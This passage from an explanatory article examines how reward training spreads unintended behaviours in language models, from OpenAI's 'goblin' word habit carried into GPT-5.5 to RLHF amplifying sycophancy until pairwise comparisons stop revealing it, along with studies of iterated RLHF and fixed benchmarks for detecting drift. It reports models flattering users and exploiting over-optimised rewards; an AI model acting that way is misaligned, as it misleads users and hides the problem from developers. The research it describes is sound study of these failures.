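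The reward for the Nerdy style favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other outputs for the same problem. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training the words also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion.

OpenAI also found many mentions of the creatures in the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5. It had started training that model before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy setting. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. It also added an instruction to suppress the habit when GPT-5.5 is used in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

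The measurements during training are good evidence that the habit spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. The evidence that recycled answers carried it into GPT-5.5 is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't report training the same model without them. The case was also unusually easy to investigate because anyone can search for "goblin", whereas no single word identifies unwarranted agreement.

### When every answer flatters

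Flattery can spread through a model's answers until comparisons between them no longer reveal it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how far one round of training shifts a behaviour. In the notation used earlier for rewards, with flattery as the behaviour:

change in share = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of answers that are flattering before training. The average of exp(r/β) is m₁ over flattering answers, m₀ over the others and Z over all answers. Training increases flattery if m₁ is greater than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half the answers are flattering, and close to zero when almost all or almost none are.

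Suppose 20% of answers flatter at first, flattery always earns one extra point of reward, β is 1, and each round starts from the model that the last one produced:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that flatter | 20% | 40% | 65% | 83% | 93% | 97% |
| Pairs in which only one answer flatters | 32% | 48% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 5% |

The second row equals 2p(1 − p), the chance that only one of two answers from the same model is flattering. Only these pairs can show whether people prefer flattery. Suppose people choose the flattering answer in 60% of them. Among 1,000 pairs, about 480 are of this kind after the first round, which is enough to detect the preference clearly. After the fifth round only about 50 are, and chance could easily produce a 60% win rate.

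A diagnostic tool that compares the answers in each pair would then probably stop flagging flattery, because almost every answer would contain it. This is an inference from how the tools work, and researchers have not observed it in a real training loop. A developer who saw no flattery on the tool's list might conclude that people don't reward it, when they had almost no answers without flattery to choose.

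If both answers in a pair flatter the user equally, new votes on them would not reverse the model's shift toward flattery. The problem is smaller if the developer has a very large dataset, or compares the model with older versions and other companies' models. It is also smaller if the answers differ in how much they flatter, even if all of them do to some extent.

In many pairs in real preference data, both answers agree with the user to the same degree. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation of the user's statement. Both answers got the same grade in 39.6% of pairs in HH-RLHF, 51.8% in Arena's data and 69.8% in Community Alignment, where one model wrote all the answers. These ties show that a large part of a preference dataset may carry no information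 about agreement, but they aren't evidence of a feedback loop, because they include pairs in which both answers challenge the user.

Rankings have a related limitation, because they depend only on the differences between models' scores. If two models both become more flattering, or both become more accurate, and voters like each of them half a point more, the ranking stays the same. Keeping an old model in the comparisons would show that the newer ones now win more often, but not why.

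### Fresh comparisons can correct some errors

The example above assumes that the reward for flattery never changes. But developers can collect new comparisons of the latest model's answers and train a new reward model on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model judged the answers in place of humans, and each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions.

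Fresh comparisons greatly reduced over-optimisation, though some remained. In the first round, pushing the chatbot too far from its starting point drove the judge's score below zero, but by the fourth round the score stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the improvement came within three rounds. The best results came from training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting the chatbot from its original version each round.

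Chatbots trained further from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. In repeated DPO, the model from one round usually becomes the reference for the next, so the penalty for drift holds the model near its latest version instead of the original. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that reusing models this way can pass on and amplify errors. In the flattery example, restarting each round from the original model would keep the share of flattering answers at 40% instead of letting it climb to 97%.

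These experiments define the judge's preferences as correct. New data can correct a reward model that predicts its judges' preferences wrongly, but if the judges like flattery, the next reward model trained on that data will favour flattery too.

How much people reward flattery depends on who votes and what they vote on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often the more agreeable answer won than lost. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Arena's data and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest when the user was right, where agreement is appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Arena's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. More votes from Arena could therefore strengthen sycophancy on such questions, while votes from Community Alignment might slightly weaken it.

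### Is sycophancy running away?

Some researchers think feedback loops are already making models more biased. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biased answers influence people's decisions, which shape the text and feedback used to train the next model. It also says that many biases appear to be growing with each generation. A feedback loop could explain that trend, but so could the many other changes developers make between generations.

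The strongest evidence against blaming preference training for sycophancy comes from models whose developers published a version after each training stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models for three kinds of sycophancy: abandoning a correct answer under pressure, echoing a user's opinions, and being too supportive in personal advice. After learning from example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points.

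If a feedback loop worked mainly through preference training, we would expect larger increases than that. OLMo 3's biggest late rise came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, when its score for echoing opinions went from 81.8% to 93.5%. Voting may also limit a feedback loop, since Prolific found that people vote for substance more often than for flattery.

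But a feedback loop can also run through the example answers a model is trained on. OpenAI says that humans or existing models write the ones it uses. If an older model learned to flatter from people's votes, its answers could teach a new model to flatter before that model is trained on any votes. Measuring when sycophancy appears in each model, as Yang and colleagues do, can't rule this out. Their results also don't cover training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a chatbot's own users.

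### Measuring sycophancy without votes

To detect drift that all models share, developers need to compare them with something that doesn't drift too, perhaps people's own advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility.

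In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic describes measuring sycophancy in real conversations with an automatic classifier that checks whether Claude pushes back, keeps its position when challenged and praises ideas only as much as they deserve. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The average alone would have hidden these differences, as it did for the physics questions in the Dolci experiments.

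In October 2026, Meta's researchers published SycoDrift, a fixed set of 3,298 messages from imaginary users. Each message includes a claim labelled, for instance, as false or disputed. A language model uses these labels to judge whether an answer wrongly agreed with the claim. In two checks, its judgements matched people's about 92% of the time.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a matching profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This makes OpenAI's suspicion about memory more plausible, although a profile is only one kind of memory. They also trained a small Llama model using an AI judge instructed to emphasize values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model's rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than when the judge was instructed to play those values down. However,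 they had picked values likely to cause problems, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

Because the messages and labels stay the same, a developer can test each new model on them and detect a rise in flattery even if every competitor's model has changed in the same way. The language model that grades the answers has to stay the same too, since a newer one might penalise flattery less.
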